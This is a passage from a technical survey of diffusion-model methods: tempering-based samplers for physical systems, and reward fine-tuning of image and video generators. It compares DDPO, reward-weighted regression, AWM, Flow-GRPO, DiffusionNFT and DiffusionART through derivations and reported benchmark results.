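Another way to reach a lower temperature is to extrapolate from two models at higher ones. Rissanen, OuYang and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Tempering Sampler with Diffusion*, begin with parallel tempering, a form of MCMC that runs chains at several temperatures and lets them exchange configurations. They run it only at the two highest temperatures and train a diffusion model at each. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores at temperatures $T_1<T_2$, the estimate for a lower temperature $T$ is

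$$s_T\approx(1+w)\,s_1-w\,s_2,\qquad w=\frac{T_1-T}{T_2-T_1}.$$

This has the same form as classifier-free guidance, with the hotter model in the place of the model that ignores the prompt.

For the energy $x^2/2$ and noise of variance 1, the score at temperature $T$ is $-x/(T+1)$. Extrapolating the scores at temperatures 2 and 1.5 to temperature 1 gives $-0.467x$, close to the correct $-0.5x$. Multiplying the score at temperature 1.5 by 1.5 is less accurate, giving $-0.6x$. Without noise, however, multiplication is exact and extrapolation gives a score that is 17% too weak. Rissanen and colleagues expect errors at low noise to matter little for sample quality.

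The method corrects the extrapolated samples by resampling them with importance weights, clipped at a chosen quantile, and then runs parallel tempering briefly. The next model trains on the corrected samples. On a 32-dimensional target with many clusters, the distance between generated and true samples was 4.99, compared with 5.84 without importance resampling and 24.59 without extrapolation.

That target required 5.3 million energy evaluations, compared with 1 to 18 billion for the other neural samplers tested. Most of this reduction comes from using conventional simulation, since running parallel tempering at every temperature and fitting one diffusion model at the end took 8 million evaluations and reached a distance of 5.04. On alanine dipeptide, with the same budget for both, this simpler approach matched the distribution of backbone angles better (a KL divergence of 0.03 against 0.07),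 while the ladder of models gave real samples a higher likelihood. Fine-tuning at each temperature also made the ladder take longer to run than parallel tempering.

### An exact chain on a lattice

*Lattice Configuration Generation with a Self-Learning Diffusion Model* applies the ladder to a square grid of angles in which neighbors tend to align. It starts from uniformly random angles, which are exact samples at $\beta=0$.

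Later levels use the model inside a Markov chain. The model proposes a whole new configuration, and an accept-or-reject test compares the old and new configurations by their energies and the probabilities of their noising and denoising paths. If the test rejects the proposal, the chain repeats the old configuration. This rule preserves the target distribution, so a poor network causes more rejections and slows the chain but doesn't bias the results in the long run. Samples from the chain, weighted by the change in energy, train a new network for the next level.

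A step down the ladder goes ahead only if the weighted samples have an effective size of at least 2,000 and an effective fraction of at least 10%. On the 8-by-8 grid, a step from $\beta=0.6$ to 0.75 would have left an effective fraction of 6% to 7%, so the next level was 0.7 instead. The effective fraction was also lower in higher dimension. The first step left 68% on the 4-by-4 grid and 19.5% on the 8-by-8 grid, which has four times as many angles. The 19.5% is close to the fourth power of 0.68, which is about 21%.

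At $\beta=1$, the chain accepted 37% of proposals on the smaller grid and 24% on the larger one. A network trained directly on samples from an exact chain at $\beta=1$ also reached 24% on the larger grid, so learning from its own samples down the ladder barely lowered the model's acceptance rate. In long runs on the smaller grid, the average energy was −1.4113, within 1.4 standard errors of the exact value, −1.4117.

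On a single processor core, training took 6 minutes per level on the smaller grid and 16 to 20 minutes on the larger one. Each proposal on the larger grid then required 512 network evaluations. Simple local moves using the exact energy gradient needed no network and often mixed about as well or better per iteration. The tests also stopped short of the phase transition at $\beta\approx1.12$, near which conventional chains usually become slow and a learned generator would be most useful.

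### Starting points and costs

| Method | First samples | Way to the next temperature | Correction | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | SMC from a simple reference | Reweighting, with one model for all levels | Path weights and MCMC moves | 50 million to 9.1 billion energy evaluations |
| Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues | Short simulation at high temperature | Cooling during generation | Weights from a learned energy | 50 to 80 million evaluations on the two molecules |
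| Rissanen and colleagues | Parallel tempering at the two highest temperatures | Extrapolating the score | Clipped weights and short parallel tempering | 0.15 to 26 million evaluations |
| *Lattice Configuration Generation with a Self-Learning Diffusion Model* | Exact uniform samples | Reweighting | Accept-or-reject test | 6 to 20 minutes of training per level |

The systems differ, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods. Three of the methods were tested on alanine dipeptide. On that system, corrected self-training used 420 million energy evaluations, roughly eight times as many as the cooling method, and took about six hours on one graphics card. Its buffer had a lower energy error than the cooling method's (0.26 versus 1.62), but its error in the backbone angles was higher (0.40 versus 0.27).

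For a single small molecule, this upfront computation is worthwhile only if the user needs many new samples. Rissanen and colleagues propose sharing it across many similar molecules, but have not yet tested this. Each molecule would need conventional simulation only at the two highest temperatures, and a single model, given the molecule as input, would learn to generate samples at all the lower temperatures.

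## How does weighted training compare with policy gradients on image models?

In the first comparisons, from 2023, policy gradients reached higher rewards than reward-weighted training. Later work suggests that the denoising loss did not cause this gap. A method that weights this loss by advantages, which can be negative, learns many times faster than policy gradients on denoising steps. There is still little evidence that positive weights alone can match policy gradients.

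### From one round to fresh samples

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), Kimin Lee and colleagues learned a reward from human judgments and fine-tuned an image model once with a reward-weighted loss. The model got better at following prompts that specified colors, counts and backgrounds. But Fan, Watkins and colleagues reported in *DPOK* (2023) that the images often became over-saturated or stopped looking like photographs. They suspected the cause was the training data, a fixed set of images from the pretrained model.

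Their alternative, DPOK, applies a policy gradient to new images generated by the current model throughout training. The reward is ImageReward, and a KL penalty keeps the model near its pretrained state. Like the path penalties described earlier, this penalty adds up the expected divergences at the individual denoising steps. To save computation, DPOK drops the part of the exact gradient that accounts for how an early step changes the penalties of later steps, so its updates no longer follow the exact gradient of its stated objective.

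To make the comparison fairer, Fan, Watkins and colleagues also added a KL penalty to the supervised method, but with the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{pre}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$. With strength $\gamma$, this penalty adds $-\gamma\log p_\theta(x)$ to the loss of every pretrained sample, which changes the weight from $r(x)$ to $r(x)+\gamma$. Adding this constant to the reward reduces the gain from linear weights, as shown earlier. A second version penalizes the distance between the two networks' predictions, much like the earlier Wasserstein penalty.

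DPOK generally did better than the supervised methods on both prompt matching and image quality. But it used both fresh samples and a different loss, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

### How DDPO turns denoising into decisions

Black and colleagues developed DDPO at the same time and compared it with several rounds of weighted training. In DDPO, the state is the prompt, the noise level and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The sampler draws that image as

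$$x_{k-1}=\mu_\theta(x_k,k,c)+\nu_k z_k,$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is the mean that the network predicts, $\nu_k$ is a fixed standard deviation and $z_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise. Up to a constant, the log probability of the step is $-\|x_{k-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2/(2\nu_k^2)$.

The probability of a whole path is the product of its step probabilities and the probability of its starting noise, which doesn't depend on $\theta$. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

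$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0,c)]=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_{k=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{k-1}\mid x_k,c)\Big].$$

For a single step, the gradient of the log probability with respect to the mean is $z_k/\nu_k$. If the noise pushed a step upward, the update raises that step's mean when the finished image scored above average and lowers it when the image scored below average. Most of these pushes had little effect on the image's score, and the updates they cause cancel only over many samples.

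This formula requires images from the current model, so it allows only one update per batch. A second version multiplies each term by the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one, which allows several updates per batch. As in PPO, clipping removes the incentive to move a step's probability further once it has changed by a set amount, which is only 0.01% here.

### The comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4

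Black and colleagues tested three rewards: small JPEG files, large JPEG files and a predicted aesthetic rating. The prompts named 398 kinds of animals for the file-size tasks and 45 for the aesthetic task. DDPO reached higher rewards than weighted regression on all three tasks for the same number of reward evaluations. DDPO did slightly better with probability ratios than without them. Weighted regression performed about equally well with exponential weights and 0/1 weights.

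The methods also used their data very differently. The table shows what the published settings imply for a run of 50,000 generated images.

| | Exponential weights | 0/1 weights | DDPO with ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated per round | 10,000 | 10,000 | 256 |
| Images kept for training | 10,000 | 1,000 | 256 |
| Updates per round | 400 | 400 | 4 |
| Average uses of each kept image | 5 | 51 | 1 |
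| Rounds | 5 | 5 | 195 |
| Total updates | 2,000 | 2,000 | 781 |

DDPO updated the model that generated its training images about 40 times as often as weighted regression did. But weighted regression made more training updates in total, so a lack of training steps doesn't explain its lower reward. The comparison measured only reward, with no penalty for leaving the pretrained distribution and no score for diversity.

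Classifier-free guidance caused a separate problem. When Black and colleagues fine-tuned only the prediction made with the prompt, the 0/1 method deteriorated quickly after the first round. They suspected that each update made the guidance strength less suitable, so later rounds trained on degraded images. They solved this by training the guided prediction itself, which makes the ideal result of a round a tilted version of the distribution that guided sampling generates. The change made no difference in a single round but was essential in later ones.

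### Policy gradients as denoising with noisier targets

DDPO's loss is closely related to weighted denoising. In their proof, Xue and colleagues consider a step from noise level $t$ to a slightly lower level $s$.

1. The log probability of the step is a squared error that is linear in the network's output inside the square. In an ideal sampler, the pair $(x_s,x_t)$ has the same joint distribution whether one removes noise from $x_t$ or adds it to $x_s$. Maximizing the log probability is then equivalent to regressing the score on $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid x_s)$.
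2. For a given finished image $x_0$ and noisy image $x_t$, the average of this target over all possible $x_s$ is $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid x_0)$. That is the target of ordinary denoising.
3. The advantage depends only on the finished image and the prompt, so it multiplies both targets by the same number. The two expected gradients therefore point in the same direction at each noise level.

After several updates on the same batch, the two methods can diverge.

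How much noisier DDPO's target is depends on the size of the step. On the straight-line path, the target based on $x_s$ has extra variance in every coordinate, equal to

$$\kappa(s,t)=\frac{(1-t)^2s^2}{t^2\big(t^2(1-s)^2-s^2(1-t)^2\big)}.$$

This added variance is zero at $s=0$, where the target uses the finished image, and grows without limit as $s$ approaches $t$. In the Gaussian example with standard normal data, the clean target has variance 2 at $t=0.5$. A step to $s=0.45$ adds 8.1, making the total about five times as large, and a step to $s=0.49$ adds 48. A sampler with finer steps approximates the ideal process more closely, but each step then contains less information about where the path is going relative to its own random noise.

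Xue and colleagues also measured the variance on real data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the variance at one high noise level was 597 for the clean target and about 891,000 for the noisy one. On ImageNet-64, a larger and more varied collection, the values were 1,181 and 3.56 million. The pretraining runs mentioned earlier used these two collections and kept the architecture, noise schedule and optimizer the same for both targets. Those runs involved no reward, so they isolate the effect of the target but don't show how large it is in reinforcement learning.

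### Advantage Weighted Matching against Flow-GRPO

By 2025, Flow-GRPO, by Liu and colleagues, was the usual policy gradient method for flow-matching models. As *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026) describes it, the model generates a group of images for each prompt. An image's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Flow-GRPO needs the probability of each sampling step, so it replaces the deterministic sampler with an equivalent stochastic one.

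Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM), the method of Xue and colleagues, also starts from groups of images but discards their denoising paths. It adds fresh noise to each finished image $x$ and, at the first update on a batch, follows the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(x,c)\,\|v_\theta-(\epsilon-x)\|^2+\beta\,\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2\big].$$

Here $A$ is the advantage and $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the velocity of a reference model. The main experiments used 24 images per prompt, six noise levels per image and one update per batch. The reference was a moving average of the model being trained, so the penalty slowed the model's changes without keeping it close to its pretrained state. Any sampler can generate the images. A deterministic and a stochastic sampler gave very similar results when the reward was text legibility or ImageReward.

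On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, AWM raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.98, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95. AWM reportedly matched Flow-GRPO's score 16.5 times faster, measured in computing time, and then continued to improve. The table gives results on two other rewards, text accuracy and PickScore (a network's prediction of human preference). FLUX is another open text-to-image model.

| Model and reward | Before | Flow-GRPO | GPU hours | AWM | GPU hours |
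|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 0.59 | 0.89 | 416 | 0.92 | 22 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 21.72 | 23.01 | 956 | 23.11 | 28 |
| FLUX, text | 0.59 | 0.95 | 344 | 0.95 | 40 |
| FLUX, PickScore | 22.20 | 23.08 | 339 | 23.08 | 50 |

With longer training, AWM reached a text accuracy of 0.99 on FLUX in 147 hours and a PickScore of 24.03 on Stable Diffusion in 992 hours.

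The loss accounts for only part of the speed-up on GenEval. The run that was 16.5 times faster also used a different sampler, no guidance, a different factor for each noise level and a different reference model. In an earlier experiment with Flow-GRPO's sampling settings, AWM reached the same score of 0.95 about eight times faster. The later settings use 14 sampling steps instead of 20, and without guidance each step takes one network evaluation instead of two. This reduction in computation could explain the remaining factor of two. On text accuracy, AWM was already almost 24 times faster with the earlier settings.

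Other groups' results support the main finding. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) reran AWM from its released code with a different batch size and again reached a GenEval reward of 0.95. Choi and colleagues found that estimating likelihood from the finished image mattered more than the choice of policy-gradient loss. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) presents another method that learns faster than Flow-GRPO. The paper attributes Flow-GRPO's drift in visual style to its noisier updates. Flow-GRPO reached a PickScore of 23.43 in that comparison, so it can score higher than the 23.01 in the table.

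The evidence on image diversity is weaker. Xue and colleagues show four varied FLUX images for each of four prompts after 600 updates, but report no diversity score.

### What explains the 2023 result?

AWM uses the same denoising loss as reward-weighted regression, but it gives poor images negative weights, which push the model away from them. Reward-weighted regression gives them small positive weights. AWM's success therefore suggests that the loss was not the main reason for the poor 2023 result, but it doesn't show that positive weights are sufficient.

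A missing baseline can't explain the result, because both versions already weighted each image relative to others for the same prompt.

The exponential version may have done poorly because its target was too cautious. The settings list an inverse temperature of 0.2, or $\lambda=5$. If this applied to the raw aesthetic ratings, which run from 1 to 10, an image rated one point higher got only 22% more weight per round, and five rounds of perfect fitting would only reach the target of one round at $\lambda=1$. The 0/1 version had a far more ambitious target, since keeping the best 10% in each of five rounds of perfect fitting would leave only the best 1 in 100,000 of the pretrained model's images. Both versions performed about equally well, so something they shared probably held them back, such as how they refitted the network.

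Weighted training may have done worse than DDPO because it reused images heavily. In the file-size tasks, each round had about 25 images per prompt, and the 0/1 version trained on the best two or three about 50 times each. Weighted training never matched DDPO in the test of more frequent rounds described earlier, but that test can't rule out this explanation, because Black and colleagues kept 400 updates per round. With rounds as small as DDPO's, the exponential version would have used each image about 200 times, compared with once in DDPO.

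The effect of negative weights is hard to separate from the effect of reusing images. Suppose four images have weights 1, 1, 2 and 4. Subtracting the average gives −1, −1, 0 and 2. If the model already predicts the correct average velocity for its own images, training on them with equal weights has zero expected gradient. Both sets of weights then give the same expected first update, though the centered weights usually make it less noisy. The two methods differ in later updates on the same images, because positive weights let the model settle at a tilted distribution, while negative weights can keep pushing it away from poor samples.

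A cleaner test would use the denoising loss with one update per batch and change only whether the weights are centered. Neither the 2023 experiments nor the comparison between AWM and Flow-GRPO did this.

### Recent tests with positive weights

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026) used reward-weighted regression as a baseline in *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow*. They had to adapt it because the model generates a CIFAR-10 image in a single step. The table compares the results with those of their own method. The file-size rewards are in kilobytes, with a minus sign when smaller files are better, and the dog reward comes from a classifier. Lower FID is better.

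| Reward | Before | Weighted regression | FID | New method | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large files | 1.30 | 0.92 | 162 | 1.62 | 56 |
| Small files | −1.30 | −0.86 | 175 | −0.95 | 162 |
| Dogs | −7.71 | −5.56 | 35 | −0.87 | 68 |

On the first task, weighted regression lowered the reward it was meant to raise. Exponential weights can't do this if the model fits the weighted samples perfectly, so the failure must come from how the model was refit. The new method also uses positive exponential weights, but applies them in an adversarial loss, where a second network learns to tell the model's images from the reward-weighted ones. It also limits how far images move at each stage. Positive weights can therefore raise this reward when the model is refit differently.

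In a two-dimensional test with eight target clusters, weighted regression and the other baselines mostly either generated a ring joining the clusters or failed to separate them. Hwang and colleagues did not run a policy gradient on the same one-step model. They quote results for DPOK on an older 20-step model, but that model's FID was already 29.9 before fine-tuning, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two losses.

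DPOK also outperformed Denker and colleagues' importance-corrected training on Stable Diffusion 1.5, though the latter's strong penalty and small buffer may account for some of the gap.

### A common formula for reward fine-tuning

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, wrote many fine-tuning methods as a regression on a corrected score:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[C_1\Big(\|s_\theta-(s_{\text{pre}}+\hat\Psi)\|^2+C_2\,\|s_\theta-s_{\text{old}}\|^2\Big)\Big].$$

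The factors $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the noise level, and the second term limits each update. The ideal correction $\Psi$ is $\nabla\log h$, the term the h-transform adds to steer the sampler toward the tilted distribution. No one can compute it exactly for images, and the methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

DDPO, DPOK and Flow-GRPO use the same basic estimate, the reward of one finished image multiplied by the noise $z_k$ drawn at the step. This estimate needs no reward gradient, but its variance is high, especially at low noise levels. Methods that differentiate the reward often evaluate it on a quick guess at the finished image. Their estimates vary less but are badly biased at high noise levels, where the guess is poor. In small experiments, a somewhat biased estimate could be more accurate than an unbiased one for the same amount of computation, and subtracting the average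 reward reduced the error without extra computation.

Lee and colleagues used this analysis to improve TempFlow-GRPO, a variant of Flow-GRPO that tries several continuations from the same noisy image. GenEval scores depend mostly on an image's layout, which forms early in sampling, so they concentrated the extra continuations at high noise levels. Their model scored 0.97 with an estimated fifth of the training that TempFlow-GRPO needed. The fraction is approximate because they took the baseline from TempFlow-GRPO's published graph instead of rerunning the method.

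One round of reward-weighted regression from the pretrained model has the same ideal solution, but it learns the corrected score without estimating the correction separately. Lee and colleagues interpret DiffusionNFT, a recent method, as a form of reward-weighted regression, but they found that it doesn't reduce exactly to their formula. Their experiments therefore help compare policy gradients with reward-gradient methods but don't settle how either compares with weighted regression.

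### Tests on video

Generating samples takes up most of the computation in training many-step models, especially for long videos. In *FewStepRL*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) therefore fine-tuned models that need only a few steps. They adapted Flow-GRPO, AWM, DiffusionNFT and methods that use the reward's gradient, and compared seven implementations in a shared codebase. They used few-step versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for images and the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 for video.

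The usual denoising loss doesn't fit such models directly. Its target is the velocity at one noise level, but a few-step network predicts the average velocity over a long interval. The two differ wherever the path curves. Lin and colleagues recover the velocity at a single noise level either from how the network's average changes along the path or from a second network. On images, the adapted versions of Flow-GRPO, AWM and DiffusionNFT all achieved better GenEval2 scores than the original losses applied unchanged. (GenEval2 is another test of how well images follow their prompts.)

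In the image and video experiments, methods that follow the reward's gradient worked best when that gradient was available and practical to compute. For other rewards, the DiffusionNFT versions generally reached high scores in relatively few rounds, though a round sometimes took longer. Versions with a second network took less time per round on images but more on video, and their scores often fell further on measures outside the training reward. None of the methods was plain reward-weighted regression, so these video results compare policy gradients with newer uses of the denoising loss, but not with positive weights alone.

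## What changes when poor samples get negative weights?

A negative weight pushes the model away from a poor sample, whereas a small positive weight only makes the model imitate it less. With negative weights, the squared loss has no minimum at some noisy points, so the methods below also pull the model toward an earlier version of itself. If that earlier model is accurate, the ideal result is again an ordinary tilted distribution. In practice, several groups have seen training collapse when all weights were positive, but keep improving the reward when poor samples got negative weights.

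### What a poor sample teaches

When all weights are positive, a poor image gets a small weight, but the loss still pushes the model to imitate it. *SIFR* gives this and the concentration on a few best samples as the two reasons that repeated reward weighting fails.

Negative weights help partly because centering the weights makes the first update less noisy. *AdvantageFlow* (Kveton, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the positive weight $1+\eta A(x)$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\eta$ is a small step size. The part of the loss with weight 1 ignores the reward. For $\eta=0.1$ and advantages with variance 1, dropping that part reduces the variance of the first gradient about a hundredfold, if the size of the prediction errors doesn't depend on the advantage. The remaining loss gives every below-average sample a negative weight.

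### Why the loss loses its minimum

Suppose a clean value of −1 produces a certain noisy point three times as often as a clean value of +1. The model's estimate of the clean value there is −0.5. Let −1 be a poor sample with advantage −1, and +1 a good one with advantage +1. For an estimate $z$, the signed loss is

$$-\tfrac34(z+1)^2+\tfrac14(z-1)^2=-\tfrac12z^2-2z-\tfrac12.$$

This parabola opens downward. Gradient descent from −0.5 moves $z$ up toward the good sample at +1, but then passes it and keeps accelerating. The formula from the second section, which divides the weighted average of the targets by the average weight, gives $z=-2$, which here maximizes the loss.

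The loss has no minimum if the average advantage $\mathbb{E}[A\mid x_t]$ is negative at some noisy point $x_t$. Centered advantages average zero overall, so this average is negative at some points unless it is zero at all of them. *RIFT* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where a negative weight on a log likelihood also leaves the loss without a minimum, and the gradient with respect to an answer's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

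A pull toward the old model $v_{\text{old}}$, which generated the samples, restores the minimum. With the loss $A\|v-u\|^2+\gamma\|v-v_{\text{old}}\|^2$, where $u=\epsilon-x$ is the usual velocity target, the best prediction is

$$v=\frac{\mathbb{E}[A\,u\mid x_t]+\gamma\,v_{\text{old}}}{\mathbb{E}[A\mid x_t]+\gamma},$$

provided the denominator is positive. Kveton and colleagues clip advantages to between −1 and 1, so any $\gamma>1$ makes the loss convex for every sample.

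If $v_{\text{old}}$ equals the average velocity $\mathbb{E}[u\mid x_t]$, the formula is the same as for the positive weight $A+\gamma$. In the example, $\gamma=2$ moves the estimate from −0.5 to 0, and so do weights of 1 on the poor sample and 3 on the good one. The target is then the old distribution multiplied by $1+A/\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is too small, this factor is negative for some samples, and the target is not a valid probability distribution. In this ideal case, positive weights could therefore reach the same target distribution as a stable signed method. The practical differences come from gradient noise and errors in the old model.

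### DiffusionNFT

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, obtain a convex loss by a different route. They clip the advantage to between −1 and 1 and convert it to a grade $(1+A)/2$ between 0 and 1, which they treat as the probability that a sample is good. They then define two velocities on either side of the old one:

$$v^{+}=v_{\text{old}}+\beta(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}),\qquad v^{-}=v_{\text{old}}-\beta(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}).$$

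Here $\beta>0$ is a setting that controls the size of the update. The loss fits $v^+$ to good samples and $v^-$ to poor ones:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1+A}{2}\|v^{+}-u\|^2+\tfrac{1-A}{2}\|v^{-}-u\|^2\Big].$$

Both weights are non-negative. The push away from poor samples comes from $v^-$, because moving $v^-$ toward a poor sample moves $v_\theta$ in the opposite direction.

Write $d=v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}$. Expanding the squares gives $\beta^2\|d\|^2-2\beta A\,d\cdot(u-v_{\text{old}})$ plus a term without $\theta$, and completing the square gives

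$$L=\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|v_\theta-v_{\text{target}}\|^2\big]+\text{const},\qquad v_{\text{target}}=\frac{A}{\beta}\,u+\Big(1-\frac{A}{\beta}\Big)v_{\text{old}}.$$

The method is therefore plain regression to a blend of the sample's velocity $u$ and the old velocity. For a poor sample, the coefficient of $u$ is negative, so the target lies on the opposite side of the old velocity from $u$.

Averaging the target over the samples behind $x_t$ gives the best prediction. If the old model is accurate, it is

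$$v^*=v_{\text{old}}+\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,u\mid x_t).$$

The update follows the covariance between reward and velocity, the same direction as a very small step of Tilt Matching. For larger steps, $v^*$ is generally not the velocity of a tilted distribution, because the formula doesn't divide by an average weight. In the example, the covariance between advantage and clean value is 0.75, so $\beta=1$ moves the estimate from −0.5 to 0.25. At $\beta=0.1$, which Zheng and colleagues use for faster progress, the ideal estimate would be 7, far outside the range of the data. Training therefore relies on taking only a few gradient steps before drawing new samples.

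On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiffusionNFT raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 in more than 5,000. Across four single-reward tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO in elapsed time. The starting score of 0.24 was measured without classifier-free guidance. With guidance, the same model scores 0.63, so more than half of the gain makes up for the missing guidance. Flow-GRPO trained with guidance, which takes more computation, so the loss doesn't account for the whole speed-up.

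Zheng and colleagues also trained one model on five rewards. It scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on text accuracy and 23.80 on PickScore. Three Flow-GRPO models, each trained on one of these measures, scored 0.95, 0.92 and 23.50 respectively on the measure they were trained on, but much worse on the other two.

When they removed the part of the loss for poor samples, the reward collapsed almost at once.

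### The gap between sampling and ideal velocity

In theory, that collapse shouldn't happen, because the good and poor samples imply the same direction of improvement, so either part of the loss should be enough on its own. In *DiffusionART*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the assumption that the old model is accurate.

Perfect training on a model's own samples would produce their ideal velocity, $v_{\text{ideal}}=\mathbb{E}[u\mid x_t]$. This generally differs from $v_{\text{old}}$, the velocity that the sampler used to generate them. Coarse sampling steps are one possible cause. Suppose the velocity is exactly right for standard normal data, but the sampler takes ten equal steps. The samples then have a standard deviation of 0.88 instead of 1. If a second model is trained perfectly on these samples without any reward and uses the same sampler, its samples have a standard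 deviation of 0.77. This retraining would be harmless with an exact sampler, but here it narrows the distribution every round.

Three quantities at each noisy point determine how this gap enters DiffusionNFT:

- $e=v_{\text{ideal}}-v_{\text{old}}$ is the gap.
- $q$ is the average grade of the samples that could have produced $x_t$, so $2q-1=\mathbb{E}[A\mid x_t]$.
- $g$ is the covariance between grade and velocity at $x_t$, so $2g=\mathrm{Cov}(A,u\mid x_t)$. It is the useful direction.

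At the first update, $v_\theta=v_{\text{old}}$. The downhill direction of the loss, divided by $2\beta$, is $\mathbb{E}[A(u-v_{\text{old}})\mid x_t]$. The average of a product is the covariance plus the product of the averages, so the force on the velocity is

$$\mathbb{E}[A(u-v_{\text{old}})\mid x_t]=2g+(2q-1)\,e.$$

The good samples alone contribute $g+qe$, and the poor samples alone contribute $g-(1-q)e$. So training on good samples pulls the model toward the ideal velocity of its own output, whatever the reward, and training on poor samples pushes it away. In tests by Wan and colleagues, training collapsed with either set of samples alone but worked well with both.

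Together, the two parts double $g$ and mostly cancel $e$, but the cancellation is exact only where $q=1/2$. At pure noise, $x_t$ contains no information about the finished sample, so $q=1/2$ if clipping hasn't shifted the average. At lower noise levels, $x_t$ reveals more about quality, so $q$ can differ from $1/2$. Where $q=0.9$, the force is $2g+0.8e$. Centering the rewards balances good and poor samples over each prompt but not at each noisy point.

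The collapses fit this account but are indirect evidence, because the tests removed part of the loss while leaving the gap in place.

### Why a lagged model stabilizes training

Even with both parts of the loss, DiffusionNFT collapses if $v_{\text{old}}$ is always the latest model. Zheng and colleagues therefore make $v_{\text{old}}$ lag behind by using a moving average of the parameters over past rounds. In their tests, too little lag caused collapse, and too much made learning very slow. The right amount depended on the task. The standard schedule retains at most 50% of the previous average in each round, but training on text accuracy needed up to 99.9%.

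A lagged model supplies slightly older samples and also appears in the regression target. In the expanded loss, the target produces the term $\beta^2\|d\|^2$, which pulls $v_\theta$ back toward $v_{\text{old}}$. This pull is zero when the two are equal, so it has no effect if the old model is always the latest one and each batch gets a single update.

Wan and colleagues separated the two effects with two ablations. In one, the lagged model still generated the samples, but the target used the current model's velocity instead of the lagged model's. Training collapsed, so older samples alone did not keep it stable. In the other, they dropped the lagged model and split each batch in half, with one update on each half. The first update moved the model, so the pull was active during the second. This run didn't collapse during the test, but its reward rose 15.2 times more slowly.

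They traced the slowdown to how the two forces add up across samples. Over the first 18 rounds, the pull was 9.4 times smaller than the reward signal when measured on the predicted velocities, but its gradient on the network's parameters was 4.9 times larger. They tentatively suggest that reward signals from different samples point in different directions and largely cancel, whereas the pulls reinforce each other. Two updates aren't always enough. On text accuracy, a similar run with $\beta=0.1$ fell briefly to almost zero reward before recovering.

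Kveton and colleagues provide independent evidence that the pull matters. They varied $\gamma$ from 0.2 to 5 with everything else fixed. Low values made training unstable, high values made it slow, and values near 1 worked best.

### The proposed fix, and results on video

DiffusionART does not use the ideal velocity. For each prompt $c$, it computes the covariance between the group's rewards and finished samples, then rescales it to a fixed size. The result, $G(c)$, points from worse samples toward better ones. Each iteration has four steps.

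1. Generate a group of samples for each prompt with a deterministic sampler, and record the noisy states it visits and the velocities it uses.
2. Compute $G(c)$ for each prompt.
3. Set the target at every visited state to the recorded velocity, shifted by $G(c)$ toward better samples.
4. Update the model on half of the batch, then on the other half, with the same kind of target. The second update skips states whose velocity has already moved too far and would move further.

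No term in the target contains $v_{\text{ideal}}$, so $e$ drops out, but the direction is cruder. DiffusionART applies the same $G(c)$ at every state, although the correct covariance depends on $x_t$ and matches $G(c)$, up to scale, only at pure noise. The rescaling also keeps the step large when the samples are almost equally good, so the loop has no chosen distribution to converge to.

The largest text-to-video test used HunyuanVideo, a model with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned for 400 steps with 32 prompts per step and eight videos per prompt. The reward combined the VideoReward network's scores for text alignment, visual quality and motion quality in the ratio 7:2:1. Flow-GRPO-Fast and DanceGRPO are policy gradient methods.

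| Method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 5.20 | 1.94 | 1.12 |
| Flow-GRPO-Fast | 3.15 | 1.87 | 1.67 |
| DanceGRPO | 3.92 | 1.21 | 1.69 |
| DiffusionNFT, no lagged model | 5.54 | 1.84 | −4.48 |
| DiffusionNFT, lagged model | 6.83 | 2.68 | 2.10 |
| DiffusionART | 8.97 | 4.22 | 2.11 |

DiffusionART reached a visual quality score of 5.5 after 63 GPU hours of training, while DiffusionNFT took 1,401. In another run, where the reward weighted visual and motion quality equally and left out text alignment, DiffusionART matched DiffusionNFT's average reward late in training with one-twelfth of the GPU hours.

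Both additions to the method matter. With one update per batch, DiffusionART's text accuracy rose quickly and then slowly fell. Without the rule that skips some states, the reward on HunyuanVideo dropped around step 200 before recovering, but the rule made little difference on images.

DiffusionART's advantage over DiffusionNFT depends on how well DiffusionNFT is tuned. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where Wan and colleagues used DiffusionNFT's published settings for each task, the two methods learned about equally fast. On the larger image model FLUX, DiffusionART scored 0.97 on GenEval and DiffusionNFT scored 0.85, but DiffusionNFT ran with the settings chosen for the smaller model. The video scores come from the same reward network that guided training, and the comparison doesn't measure diversity.

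### Other signed methods

*SIFR* shows that several recent methods follow the gradient of the same loss, which is a signed error plus a pull toward one or two reference models. One of these methods comes from *FlowAWR* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026). The table leaves out factors that depend only on the noise level.

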